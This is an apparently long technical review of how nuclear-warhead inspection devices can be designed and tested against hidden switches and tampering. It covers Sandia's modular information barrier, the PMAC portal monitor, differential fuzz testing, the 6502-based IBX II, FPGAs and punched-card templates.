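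The histogram builder is the most original part. An ordinary analyser measures the height of each pulse and then sorts the measurements into a thousand or more channels. Sandia's module would sort the pulses directly, without measuring their exact heights. Small switches or dials on the module set the boundaries between channels, so an inspector can read the settings by eye. The first prototype design, which Polack and colleagues described in a talk on the same work, had 16 channels with adjustable widths and gaps between them.

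Having so few channels also makes the module easier to test. If each of the 16 channels had a 16-bit counter, the counters should be independent of each other, so they could be tested separately. Stepping all 16 through every value would take only about a million steps, whereas testing every combination of their 256 bits would be infeasible.

Neutron measurements need one extra part, a "time gate counter". It counts the neutrons that arrive in a short interval and produces a voltage pulse proportional to their number. The histogram builder can then sort these pulses as it sorts gamma-ray pulses, so the inspector has one design to check instead of two.

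It is less clear whether 16 channels are enough. TRIS analyses 16, but it derives them from a spectrum with 1,024. TRADS records 4,096 and uses some of them, because it has to separate closely spaced lines. Several histogram builders could work side by side, but this would add hardware to inspect. Polack and colleagues also had no settled way to calibrate an instrument with a few channels of unequal width. They had not yet built and tested the modules or worked out how to detect tampering with them.

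### What one-way flow prevents

In an ordinary spectrometer, the computer sets the detector's voltage and amplification, starts and stops the measurement, and receives data as they arrive. A hidden switch in its program could change those settings when it detected a certain object, and the rest of the instrument would then correctly process a false measurement.

In Sandia's design, the processor has no line back to the detector. The settings are on the modules, and the histogram builder releases its data only after the measurement is over. The processor therefore can't shift the spectrum or prolong a measurement until it produces a desired result. The processor also never receives the arrival times of individual pulses, so nobody can use them to send it a signal.

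Because the processor cannot send commands back, an inspector can test the detector, the signal conditioning and the histogram builder with the processor unplugged, and the results should still hold once it is plugged in. Otherwise, the inspector would have to test all four together.

The hardware has to physically enforce the signal direction shown on the diagram, though. Ordinary wires can carry signals both ways, and a shared power supply connects all the modules it feeds. A light source facing a light sensor is one way to make a digital link hard to reverse. Polack and colleagues had not finished the specifications for the connections when they presented the design.

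One-way flow doesn't protect the verdict, because the processor receives the histogram and decides whether the item passes. An altered processor can report a pass for an item that should fail. The short histogram and the randomness of radioactive decay limit what could trigger this. A channel that should contain 10,000 counts typically varies by about 100 from one measurement to the next, so a host cannot present an object that produces an exact set of numbers. The trigger would have to be a coarser pattern, which a tester has a better chance of finding. With unclassified test sources, the inspector can also read the histogram and repeat the calculation on another computer, but a real warhead's histogram is secret.

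### A portal monitor in separate boxes

The United States and the United Kingdom have built a similar but simpler device, the Portal Monitor for Arms Control (PMAC). The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) traces it to a joint exercise in 2011, in which the two countries practised monitoring the dismantlement of a warhead. They began work on the monitor in 2013. It had to detect small quantities of fissile material, and both sides had to be able to approve it for use inside a nuclear weapons facility. The countries designed it together from the start, so neither had to examine an unfamiliar device that the other had built.

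PMAC has separate modules for power, detection and alarm processing, each in its own enclosure that would reveal tampering. Polack and colleagues report that PMAC's circuit boards have only two layers, so that inspectors can examine them by eye and with X-rays. Because the enclosures are separate, an inspector who finds a broken seal may have to re-examine only one module.

PMAC is limited evidence of what rivals could accept, because two friendly governments built it for an easier task than recognising a warhead. A portal monitor checks whether radioactive material has passed through a door, and a simple count can be enough for that. Jennings, Alcorn and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced Portal Monitoring for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, agree that counting detectors are easier to certify but note that these detectors cannot identify isotopes with much confidence. They propose adding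 weight sensors and more advanced neutron analysis to distinguish warheads from other radioactive objects. They acknowledge that such a monitor would also have to address information barriers and stronger protection against tampering. PMAC's designers could largely avoid these problems because their task was simpler.

### Who supplies which part

If the two sides do not build everything together, they can divide the modules between them. Polack and colleagues suggest that each side supply every other module, so that each controls what goes into and comes out of the other's modules. One-way flow stops a later module from controlling an earlier one, but an altered detector could still send a coded signal forward to an altered processor. Alternating the supply addresses this weakness because a module from the other side always stands between two modules from the same side.

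The arrangement is weakest at the ends of the chain. If the host supplies the output module, none of the inspector's parts come after it, so the host could make the display show a pass regardless of the processor's result. If the inspector supplies it, the host has to worry about what else it might transmit.

The later Sandia paper *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes running the inspector's firmware on the host's circuits. It starts from the division in TRIS between a "red" side, which processes secret data, and a "black" side, which communicates the result to people. Only the red side combines parts from both parties. Each party brings its own black side, so the inspector can read the result on equipment from its own laboratory.

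The host can then keep its secrets inside circuits that it built, while the inspector decides what those circuits calculate. But the host's hardware could still change the result before either black side receives it. To do so reliably, the hardware would have to recognise what an unfamiliar program was doing, which is harder to arrange the later the host learns the program's details. Because the host will insist on reading the firmware before anyone runs it near a warhead, the inspector would be safer if the hardware went into joint custody before that reading, so that the host couldn't adapt it to the program.

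Custody matters however the two sides divide the supply of modules. Brotz argues that the supplier of a part is whichever side last had sole control of it, even if the part came from an ordinary shop. An inspector's module left alone with the host overnight therefore counts as the host's. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, had already looked for a design in which one side could provide a sensitive module that the other could trust, even if it contained complex programmable parts.

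More recent work at Sandia has partly moved away from using many simple modules. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to run the whole measurement from an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The same hardware could serve different sensors, and inspectors could reuse their procedures and some of the firmware. This is efficient, but it appears to put several tasks on one chip that the 2020 design kept separate, so more depends on checking that chip's configuration. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) explores an alternative to custom hardware, which limits how and where the two sides can process the data.

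By contrast, Marleau reports that the rotating-mask team replaced the digitisers, computers and data analysis of earlier trials with a single counter for its laboratory demonstration. Few devices for recognising warheads have come closer to being simple enough for an inspector to test completely.

### Tests that the host cannot predict

After testing the modules, the inspector still has to test the assembled device on radioactive sources. Ordinary functional tests do not expose a hidden switch. The one exception Geelhood and colleagues name is a test that forces the host to supply the trigger. A host-blind test, in which the host doesn't know what is being measured, is meant to create that situation.

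In a hypothetical test of ten identical containers, five are dummies that the host wants to pass off as warheads, and five are decoys that the inspector has secretly mixed in and that should fail. A person operating the hidden switch, perhaps by remote control, has to use it for exactly the five dummies. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 252 chance of getting them all right, and any decoy that passes reveals the deception.

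The test fails if the switch is automatic, because a device that recognises some feature of the host's dummies would pass them and still correctly reject the decoys. A host is also unlikely to lose track of containers that are supposed to hold its nuclear weapons. MacArthur and colleagues doubted that an inspector could hide a realistic source from the host, and noted that the two sides must negotiate which functional tests are possible on site.

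A more practical test lets the host handle the source but gives it no time to prepare. In the procedure for the rotating-mask detectors, the inspectors choose the position of the mask and the distance between the detector and a neutron source taken from joint custody. The host's staff set these up, and the counter runs for a fixed time. The inspectors compare the count with the value they expect for that distance. The host cannot have stored the right count in advance unless it prepared one for every possible choice.

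Testing the detector with one small source is a good check that it responds to neutrons, but an altered counter might be able to tell the test from the real measurement. The measurement uses two large items, and the inspectors see the count only during the test.

Testing modules separately reduces the need for radioactive sources, because only the detector module has to be tested with real radiation. Polack and colleagues intend inspectors to use common laboratory equipment, such as function generators, which produce electrical pulses of a chosen shape. An inspector could use one to feed a histogram builder pulses that imitate those from plutonium.

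### Comparing a device with its own past

Differential fuzz testing replaces a few predictable tests with many random ones. Fuzz testing began in the late 1980s as a way to find programming errors by feeding a program random input until it crashed. Differential testing gives the same input to two versions of a program and compares their outputs, so nobody has to know the correct answer in advance. Vavrek and colleagues combined the two methods and applied them to a radiation detector.

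Before handing over the device, the inspector runs it through a long series of random settings, keeps the series secret and records the results. The host then takes the device to certify it, and both sides use it for the inspection. When the inspector gets the device back, he or she runs the same series again. If nobody has altered the device, the two sets of results should agree apart from random noise. The inspector could also compare a suspect device with a trusted copy, but Vavrek and colleagues compared one device with its own earlier behaviour. The method tests the program, software libraries, firmware and hardware together, so it can detect changes that a check of the program's code alone would miss.

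Their detector was a four-inch cube of sodium iodide, partly surrounded by lead bricks and connected to a small Linux computer. It measured a weak caesium-137 source. Each series consisted of 100 thirty-second measurements. The team randomly varied the amplification and the width of the pulses from one measurement to the next. In one of the two experiments, it also set the computer's clock to a random time between 1 pm and 4 pm for each measurement.

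Because radioactive decay is random, two spectra from an unaltered device are never identical. Vavrek and colleagues measured the difference between them with a version of the chi-squared statistic:

χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

Here p and p′ are the counts in the same channel before and after the host had the device, and the sum runs over all 1,024 channels. If the counts differ only by chance, the squared difference should average about p + p′, so the result is close to 1. A channel with 100 counts in one spectrum and 110 in the other contributes 0.48 to the sum, while one with 100 and 150 contributes 10. The inspector raises an alarm if the result for any pair of spectra exceeds a chosen threshold.

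The team tried two alterations, both in a software library that the measurement program used. One changed the data only during the hour scheduled for the inspection. With a threshold of 2, the unaltered device caused no alarms, and the altered one exceeded the threshold in 38 of 100 measurements. This is about as expected, since roughly a third of the random clock times fell within that hour.

The other alteration adjusted the data whenever the total count differed from an expected value. For this experiment the team had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector had drifted more between the two series. The altered device exceeded this threshold in 70 of 100 measurements, and the unaltered device exceeded it in one, possibly because the device had just been switched on.

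These detections are clear, but the random settings were well suited to revealing these alterations. If a fraction f of the settings triggers an alteration, a series of N measurements misses it with probability (1 − f)^N. Ten measurements miss an alteration less than 2 percent of the time if a third of the settings trigger it, but 100 measurements miss it 99 percent of the time if only one setting in 10,000 does. Brotz proposes judging any method of comparison on many designs, some of them deliberately altered, with one organisation making the changes and another looking for them blind, whereas Vavrek and colleagues tested two changes that they had written themselves.

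The most serious gap is that a test with caesium would never trigger an alteration that acts only when it detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors may need standard uranium and plutonium sources, which are harder to transport and handle.

Temperature also causes difficulty because it changes the amplification of this type of detector, which stretches or squeezes the spectrum. The team ran both series in the same place within a few hours, but an inspector would have to compare results taken weeks apart in different buildings. That would require either a higher threshold, which lets more tampering through, or a more stable detector. Automatic correction would help, but the correcting circuit or program would be one more thing to check. Longer series also produce more false alarms unless the inspector adjusts the threshold for the number of comparisons.

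The method works best on a device with many settings and detailed output, but a good inspection device has few settings and may release only a pass or fail. Vavrek and colleagues accept that the method's use for information barriers may be limited, since these typically release between one and six bits. Dividing the device into modules partly solves this problem. An inspector who can disconnect the histogram builder can compare its complete output on unclassified sources, and would need the pass-or-fail result only to test the last two modules.

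An alteration could erase itself after the inspection, so Vavrek and colleagues suggest running the second series before the inspection, or both before and after, if the treaty permits it. If the two sides have made several copies for random selection, the inspector can cover more settings by running different series on them at the same time.

Longer testing does not help if the device already had a hidden function when the inspector recorded the first series. A backdoor introduced through the compiler or the firmware would affect both series equally, so the results would agree. Vavrek and colleagues therefore also want inspectors to have the source code, the compiled program and the compiler, but they consider checks on these necessary, not sufficient.

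## Choosing a processor: 1970s chips, microcontrollers or programmable logic

A designer can reduce the risk of a function hidden in the processor from the start by choosing a processor that both sides can understand completely, or one that nobody could have prepared for this particular job. Researchers have tried 1970s microprocessors, small modern microcontrollers and FPGAs.

They were reacting to devices that nobody outside the host's team could understand. Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* recounts that Russian inspectors visiting the United States in the early 2000s saw only a green light, with the electronics behind it hidden. One of them remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had connected a green LED to a battery.

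### What the prototypes used

Kütt and Glaser compared the data-processing parts of eight prototypes, including two from their own group at Princeton. The table shows five of them.

| Device | Processor | Clock | Operating system | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NG-AMS, main computer | PC-type (x86) | Not stated | Windows XP | Commercial products |
| NG-AMS, barrier | Intel 8051 | 12 MHz | Custom | Simple custom circuit |
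| TRIS | PC-type (586) | Not stated | ROM-DOS | Not open source |
| UK–Norway device | ATmega2560 | 16 MHz | Custom | Published schematics and software |
| IBX | Zynq-7010 (ARM cores and FPGA) | 866 MHz | Linux | Open software, closed board and chip |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM | Open cards and program |

NG-AMS, the American attribute system of 2005–2008, combined a very complicated computer with a very simple one, an Intel 8051 microcontroller. Williams, Frame and colleagues (2005), in *Advances in Information Barrier Design*, recommended the 8051 because engineers understood it well and it was so widely used that either side could easily find an expert. They also kept its program short. The chip's outputs depended only on the control panel and the latest messages from the analysis computer.

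Williams and colleagues recommended commercial products for the complicated parts because both sides would probably know them already. Familiarity proved a poor guide, since the commercial equipment made NG-AMS easier to build but harder to authenticate, as Archer notes in *Third Generation Attribute Measurement System*. The 8051 helped the host by limiting what could leave the device. It helped the inspector much less, because the answer it passed on came from a Windows computer. An inspector needs a device whose simple processor computes the verdict.

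TRIS, Sandia's template system, ran its own software on PC-type processors. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the first version also contained a programmable logic chip whose contents no software check covered. The pulse analyser was a commercial product outside the protected enclosure. Later versions used an FPGA-based analyser inside the enclosure.

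The United Kingdom and Norway came closer to a simple, open device. Their project, which began in 2007, was the first in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them developed an information barrier together. An early prototype confirmed that cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, was present. A later one measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. *Vintage computing for trusted radiation measurements* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) shows its four boards, one each for digital circuits, analogue circuits, low voltage and high voltage. The team designed the boards itself, used commercially available parts and published the schematics and software. The processor was an ATmega2560, an 8-bit microcontroller.

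### From IBX to IBX II

The Princeton group built its first device, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), in 2015. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser describe it as a cheap platform on which researchers could try out and compare their ideas. *Information barrier experimental*, a later article by the group, points out that other teams had rarely published their designs in detail, which left outsiders little to study.

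IBX was built around the Red Pitaya, a small commercial computer board whose converter measures the detector's voltage 125 million times a second. An FPGA picks out the pulses, and a program running under Linux adds up the measurements in each pulse to find the energy of the gamma ray. Because the converter can follow the raw pulse, IBX needs no separate amplifier. The rest of the electronics is one two-layer board that supplies the detector's high voltage and connects the front panel. The whole device cost about $700.

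The team made 50 one-minute measurements of a cobalt-60 source, which represented a valid item. They made another 50 with a weak caesium-137 source nearby, which represented an invalid item and raised the count rate by about 7 percent. For each measurement, the program found the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the spectrum and the template. The gap averaged 0.004 for the valid item and 0.016 for the invalid one, so a threshold of 0.010 separated them reliably.

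But IBX had few parts only because one of them, the Red Pitaya board, combined many functions. It has two processor cores, 512 megabytes of memory, a removable memory card and a USB port. Its makers had advertised "open instruments for everyone", and the software and FPGA modules were open source, but the processor, the FPGA's bitstream and the board's circuit were proprietary. An inspector could therefore read the programs but not check the hardware that ran them. For this reason, Kütt and colleagues called the board an interim solution.

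They suggested moving all the processing into the FPGA, which would make a complicated processor unnecessary. But for IBX II, Kütt and Glaser went back to the 6502, a chip so simple that enthusiasts had already reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs.

### How IBX II works

The 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and ran many early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, of which 1,019 serve only as resistors, while a modern processor has billions. Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe from the early 1980s and designed two cards for its expansion slots. One supplies the detector's high voltage, and the other turns pulses into numbers.

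A gamma ray that hits the sodium iodide crystal produces a flash of light, which the detector converts into a voltage pulse. The second card amplifies the pulse, holds its peak voltage and converts that voltage to a 12-bit number. The 6502 reads only the top eight bits, which select one of 256 channels, and adds one to that channel's count. It then resets the card for the next pulse. The whole sequence takes about 50 microseconds.

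The device stops after 262,144 (2^18) pulses. Kütt and Glaser expect about 2,000 counts per second at a distance of one metre, so a measurement takes:

262,144 / 2,000 = 131 seconds

While the card is busy with one pulse, it cannot handle another. Gamma rays arrive at random, and the probability that at least one more arrives within a time Δt, at an average rate of λ per second, is:

p = 1 − exp(−λΔt) = 1 − exp(−2,000 × 0.00005) = 9.5%

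If 2,000 pulses arrive per second and the device misses those that come while it is busy, it records about 1,818 per second and needs 144 seconds, which is still within the two to three minutes that Kütt and Glaser give. IBX collects each pulse for only 3 microseconds, so at the same rate only 0.6 percent of its pulses would overlap. However, writing to the memory card limited IBX to about 3,000 counts per second, so the faster processor brought little practical gain.

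A device that stops counting at a fixed number of pulses leaks a little information, because an inspector with a watch can work out the count rate. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the device wait until an agreed time to display the result.

The detector's amplification drifts, so the program has to calibrate every spectrum. Short pieces of welding rod around the crystal contain thorium, whose decay chain produces a peak at 2,614 keV. The program finds this peak and rescales the spectrum so that the peak falls in channel 226. A stored table then corrects for the detector's uneven response. Finding the peak and rescaling require only whole-number multiplication and division, so IBX II avoids the floating-point arithmetic that Karpius and Williams had to accept. Small calibration errors do little harm if they are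 the same each time.

Finally, the program merges the channels into 12 broad energy bins and compares them with the template:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

M is the measured count in a bin, T is the count in the template, and the sum runs over the 12 bins. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin, a measurement of 10,100 adds 1 to χ² and a measurement of 10,500 adds 25. The total number of counts is fixed, so only 11 of the bins can vary freely, and chance alone should give a χ² of about 11. The item passes if χ² stays below a threshold the two sides have negotiated.

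The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of working memory. Even that is too much memory to test exhaustively, but a person can read the whole program, which is not true of Linux.

### What the tests covered

Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a valid item and 150 of an invalid one. The valid item was a pair of small cobalt-60 sources 35 millimetres from the crystal. For the invalid item, they added a weak caesium-137 source at 140 millimetres. They set the threshold at 100, which they describe as arbitrary. The two groups of results were clearly separate.

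These were laboratory sources, not warheads. If 150 independent measurements produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 2 percent, but only for the same sources in the same positions. Warheads of one type differ in age and manufacturing details. The threshold has to allow for those differences, but loosening it makes it easier for a good imitation to pass.

Glaser and colleagues later reported 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball at an American nuclear test facility, using a sodium iodide detector and the same calibration method. The ball passed every time with a threshold of 30, which a valid item should exceed by chance about once in 1,000 measurements. This is better evidence because the object was made of plutonium. But all the measurements were of the genuine item, so they show that false alarms are rare but do not test how well the method rejects a fake.

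The old processor barely reduced performance. Kütt and Glaser measured the same sources with a modern commercial spectrometer, and once they reduced its 4,096 channels to 256, the two systems performed essentially the same. The crystal blurs the spectrum far more than the 8-bit electronics do. Princeton Engineering puts the cost of IBX II at about $250.

### How much safer an old chip is

One reason Kütt and Glaser give for trusting old hardware is its small capacity, which they think makes hidden switches and software backdoors extremely difficult to implement. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that the chips are so simple that it "basically would be impossible to build in a backdoor".

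The system's limited capacity rules out elaborate deceptions, such as a second program that secretly analyses every pulse in detail, but it doesn't rule out a hidden switch, which can be very small because it only has to recognise one condition and change one result. The 6502 also has time to run one. At 2,000 counts per second, it has an average of 500 clock ticks between pulses, and it has no deadline after the last pulse. The system's small size mainly helps the people who search it, because an extra hundred bytes would stand out in a 4,000-byte program, as would extra circuitry in an image of a chip with 4,237 transistors.

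The other reason is the chip's age. A saboteur in the 1970s or 1980s would have had to weaken a mass-market processor in a way that would defeat a device nobody had yet designed, and the weakness would have had to go unnoticed for forty years. This argument is convincing only if the individual chip, and not just its design, dates from that period.

The manufacturing date of a 6502 matters because the chip is still in production, and a newly made one could contain a modern alteration. The version Western Design Center makes today also uses a different transistor technology from the original, so the published reconstruction of the old circuit cannot serve as a reference for it. The company estimates that total production of the 6502 may have reached ten billion.

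A host could also replace an old chip with a new one that looks the same. Enthusiasts have published copies of the 6502 as software, as FPGA configurations and as a board of individual transistors. People understand the chip so well because of this work, but the same work means that a modern chip in an old package could imitate the 6502 and have plenty of room for other functions. The inspector therefore still has to take images of the chip or establish its age and origin.

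Neither reason applies to the two added cards, which Kütt and Glaser designed in the 2010s specifically for this purpose. The 6502 gets all its data from the converter on one of these cards, so if somebody altered the converter, a genuine processor would correctly analyse false data. The high-voltage supply is a closed commercial module. Kütt and Glaser chose it mainly for safety and say a designer could replace it with separate parts.

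The Apple IIe itself breaks several of the rules that Geelhood and colleagues set out. It has eight expansion slots, of which IBX II uses two. It normally has 64 kilobytes of memory, more than ten times what the program and its data need. It loads the program from a floppy disk. The prototype can also save spectra to the disk, which no host would accept near a real warhead. Kütt and Glaser regard the Apple as convenient for prototyping. They suggest that a device for real use could be a single-purpose computer with a 6502, some memory and a few other parts.

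Supply would be a problem in a long-lasting treaty. Williams and colleagues note that a field instrument has to work reliably after long periods in storage, and they want spare modules in stock so that staff can replace a faulty one immediately. Geelhood and colleagues warn that random selection uses up many spares. The remaining 1970s chips are ageing and limited in number. Buying newly made chips would solve this but give up the protection that comes from a chip's age.

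### Modern microcontrollers

A modern microcontroller is easy to replace and needs few other parts. The ATmega2560 in the UK–Norway device is also used in a popular hobby board, so an inspector can buy any number of copies without attracting attention. But the chip has many functions that a single measurement doesn't need, including four serial ports. It has 256 kilobytes of rewritable program memory, about 60 times as much as the IBX II program would fill. The manufacturer has not published the circuit, which has far more transistors than a 6502.

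Geelhood and colleagues were willing to accept some mass-market processors without seeing their internal code, on two conditions. The code had to be part of the chip's physical structure, so that a designer who bought the chip could not easily change the code without destroying the chip. Enough copies also had to be on the market for the inspector to buy one independently and compare the two. These conditions cover the fixed parts of a microcontroller but not its rewritable memory, whose contents the inspector has to check before every use.

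The argument from age also applies to microcontrollers, but less strongly. A chip made in 2010 for hobbyists and washing machines was not designed to defeat a warhead detector from 2030. People have had less time to find its flaws than those of a 6502, and it has much more room for them, but it is easier to obtain and less likely to have passed through many hands. Either chip is fast enough for a template comparison that takes two minutes, so the choice depends on whether it is easier for the inspector to prove that an old chip is genuine or to examine a new one.

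### FPGAs and custom chips

An FPGA contains a large grid of logic blocks and switches, and its bitstream determines how they are connected. The designer can include just the circuits the measurement needs, with no operating system. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) places FPGAs between ASICs and general-purpose processors in both cost and extraneous functionality. ASICs cost the most and have the least extraneous functionality.

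Geelhood and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2001 that an ASIC is not the best choice for an inspection device, even if money is no object. The manufacturer fixes an ASIC's logic in the pattern of its layers, and Geelhood's team saw no clear way for an inspector to read it back. The host could order two batches of chips that look identical but behave differently, and swap them. With a suitable FPGA, the inspector can read out the configuration and compare it bit by bit with a trusted copy.

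They preferred FPGAs that can be programmed only once to those that load their configuration each time the power comes on. The designer should block any further programming but leave the readout working. In the American demonstration system of 2000, one interface card contained an FPGA that loaded its configuration from a removable memory chip, and the designers had provided no way to check the configuration or confirm that the right one was running.

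Russian weapons scientists also favoured programmable logic. In *Trusted Processor* (2007), Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues compared it with general-purpose microprocessors and with signal processors, which are chips for fast repetitive calculations. A general-purpose microprocessor needs a set of supporting chips, which makes the device harder to understand. Signal processors were better because they have their own memory and few extra functions. Programmable logic met the requirements best because both sides could examine both the hardware and the software as source code. Its drawback was that a processor core takes a long time to develop.

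Their requirements were far beyond a 6502. They wanted at least 100 million floating-point operations per second, while a 6502 manages fewer than a million simple instructions. Their device had to find characteristic peaks in detailed gamma-ray spectra, so the choice of measurement largely decided the choice of processor. A designer who wants to use a very simple chip should therefore settle first for a template and a low-resolution detector. (Monitors for data centres would need higher speeds still.)

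Kryukov and colleagues also acknowledged that even complete documents cannot rule out a hidden switch in the hardware, because they do not show the actual structures in the silicon. In the extreme case, undocumented features of several chips could work together as a "shadow processor". Buying parts on the free market from different makers reduces this risk. Shielding the device makes it harder for a trigger signal to get in, but cannot stop one that arrives through the detector as part of the measurement.

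Later authors have been more critical of FPGAs. Polack and colleagues object that commercial radiation instruments often load proprietary code onto a high-performance FPGA, where it is hard to know exactly what is happening. GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, warns that the manufacturers' design tools and ready-made modules use proprietary formats and could contain malicious functions. *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026) lists the chip itself, the bitstream and the design software as places where a trojan could enter, and adds that the design software could also disable the tests meant to find it.

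These criticisms are compatible with the advice from 2001. Comparison with a trusted copy can show that the chip contains the agreed bitstream, but not that the bitstream does only what the source code describes, because a proprietary tool produced it. Working backwards from the bitstream to the circuit is slow and may depend on files from the original development, according to *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (2025).

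FPGAs do have one advantage similar to the one the 6502 gets from its age. The manufacturer does not know what circuit a customer will load, so it would find it difficult to build in an alteration that affects one particular measurement. This protection is strongest if the two sides buy the chips before they finish the design. It is weaker if the host can replace a chip afterwards, because by then the host knows the circuit.

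Radiation is a more ordinary danger. GTRI notes that gamma rays and energetic particles can flip configuration values in most reprogrammable chips, changing the circuit. An inspection device works next to a source of gamma rays and neutrons. Another reason to prefer an FPGA that can be programmed only once is that it stores its settings as permanent connections, which avoids this problem.

Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* describes a way to check a reprogrammable chip (FPGA) while it is operating. The designer adds a small verifier circuit to the bitstream, and an external unit contains a matching circuit. Both circuits start from a shared random key and produce sequences of values, which agree as long as the FPGA has its approved configuration. The inspector does not have to read out the configuration, but the host has to permit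 a live connection to a chip that is processing secret data.

Sandia has nevertheless chosen an FPGA for its current information barrier. Brotz and colleagues argue that all but the simplest measurements need a complex processing device, and that an FPGA has fewer unneeded functions than a microprocessor. Their plan to use the same hardware with different sensors depends on reprogramming it, which Geelhood and colleagues wanted to prevent. A compromise would be to develop the design on a reprogrammable chip and then put the agreed version on one that nobody can change.

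### Open tools and open processors

Open design software would answer part of the criticism, because both sides could read the program that produces the bitstream. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) found that open-source tools now cover most stages of chip design before manufacture. One of the most widely used is Yosys, which turns a written description of a circuit into a network of logic gates and has more than 552 contributors. For a few small FPGAs, such as Lattice's iCE40 family, volunteers have also worked out the bitstream format, so a designer can go from source code to a finished configuration without the manufacturer's software. Most large FPGAs still need that software for the final step.

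Someone could tamper with open tools too. The same paper looked at what each tool does on the computer that runs it. Yosys did not call any outside programs, but two tools that translate ordinary program code into circuits did, as did a tool for checking finished designs. An inspector would have to examine those outside programs as well. It would help if each side built the bitstream on its own computer, from the same source code and with the same version of the tools. Different results would mean that at least one computer has a problem, though matching results would not rule out a flaw in the tool that affects both.

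Open processor designs have also advanced, but mostly in ways that are of little use here. Design & Reuse, a trade publication, describes COSMIC, an open reference design that combines parts of the OpenTitan security chip with a processor called CVA6-CHERI. Its hardware prevents many common memory errors, and it can run Linux. Both features are valuable in a general-purpose computer, but an information barrier running a 4,000-byte program needs neither Linux nor the circuitry to support it.

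A dispute about a partly open security chip shows how an inspector's standard differs from an ordinary customer's. CrossBar, the manufacturer, acknowledged that one of the chip's encryption circuits no longer had a clear purpose because the company had dropped the feature it was meant for. CrossBar argued that the circuit is harmless to any application that does not use it. That is a reasonable reply to an ordinary customer, but an inspector would still have to examine the circuit or reject the chip.

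Publishing a processor's design also does not prove that a factory followed it. Both sides can read the design of an open core loaded onto an FPGA, but the FPGA itself is still a closed commercial chip. For a template comparison, the 6502 is therefore still among the best choices, if the inspector can confirm it is genuine. For a plutonium instrument that has to separate closely spaced lines, a small one-time-programmable FPGA with a bitstream from open tools looks like the best available choice, although nobody has yet demonstrated such an instrument.

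### A template on a punched card

The processor also needs a template, which must be stored between inspections, usually in an electronic memory that the host keeps. Glaser and colleagues propose storing it as holes in a punched card, like those computers used in the 1950s. The card needs only a simple electromechanical reader, which is easier to check than a memory chip and its controller. The device holds the template in electronic memory only while the power is on.

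The card holds 512 bits. The 12 energy bins take up 288 of them, with 24 bits per bin, enough for a count of more than 16 million. Another 208 bits are padding that the host chooses freely, and the last 16 are a checksum that reveals reading errors.

The host prepares the card in private by measuring one of its own warheads. At the first joint session, the device reads the card and calculates its hash, a 512-bit string that depends on every hole. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the card, or to make a different card with the same hash. The padding prevents the inspector from finding the template by hashing likely guesses until one matches. The device displays the hash, and the inspector writes it down. The device then measures a trusted reference warhead. If the warhead matches the template, both sides accept the card, and the inspector checks at every later inspection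 that the hash is the same.

The host can also cover the card with a mask that exposes only some of the holes. One mask would show the highest-value bits of each bin, which proves that the counts stay below certain limits. Another would expose all of bin 11, where most of the counts come from the thorium in the welding rods. The inspector knows roughly how many counts to expect there, and so can tell whether somebody has interfered with the calibration. To reveal more later, the host only has to cut a new mask, since the card and its hash stay the same.

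The inspector can see only what the mask exposes and relies on the hash for the rest. But the device calculates the hash, so an altered device could read a substitute card and display the old hash from memory. The display also has to show 128 characters, so it could secretly leak much more information than a red or green light could. Glaser and colleagues would prefer to recognise the card by a unique physical feature, such as the texture of its material, which would make the hash unnecessary.

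Kütt and Glaser are considering punched cards for the program as well. The 4,000 bytes of IBX II would fill 63 cards at 512 bits per card. The program is not secret, so both sides could compare every hole in the cards with the published version.

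## Publishing the design and checking the device against it

Anyone can compare a punched card with its published pattern, hole by hole. The rest of the device is harder to check, because plastic covers most of the parts and their circuits are too small to see. The published design also has to be complete, or the inspector will have nothing to compare some parts with. A good test is whether someone who has never met the designers could build a working copy from it.

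### What to publish

A schematic shows which pins connect to each other, but a designer can lay out the same schematic in many ways. Building or checking a board therefore also requires the board files, which give the exact shape of the copper on each layer and the position of every hole and part. An inspector can overlay these drawings on a photograph or X-ray image of the real board and look for differences. The parts list needs the manufacturers' full part numbers, since chips with nearly the same name can differ inside.

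To build an identical program file, outsiders need the source code, the exact compiler version and the build instructions. They also need the assembly procedure and some test results. IBX II, for example, corrects its spectra with a table that the builder has to generate after assembling the device, so each copy needs its own table. Kütt and Glaser put the schematics of their cards and their measured spectra online. A second team could measure similar sources with its copy and check whether the results are similar.

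Chips are the largest gap in a published design. Engineers describe a digital chip's logic in a kind of programming language. Software turns this description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which gives the shape of every layer the factory makes. An inspector needs the layout to compare a chip with its design, but ordinary commercial chips come only with a datasheet, which describes how the chip behaves from the outside. Even designers who want to publish everything often can't, because the layout contains small standard circuits, called cells, whose drawings belong to the factory or its suppliers.

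### Sound, matching and unchanged

An inspector with all the design files still has to find out whether the published design is sound, whether the device in the room matches it, and whether the device has changed since someone checked it. Publishing the design directly helps with only the first question, and doesn't fully answer even that one.

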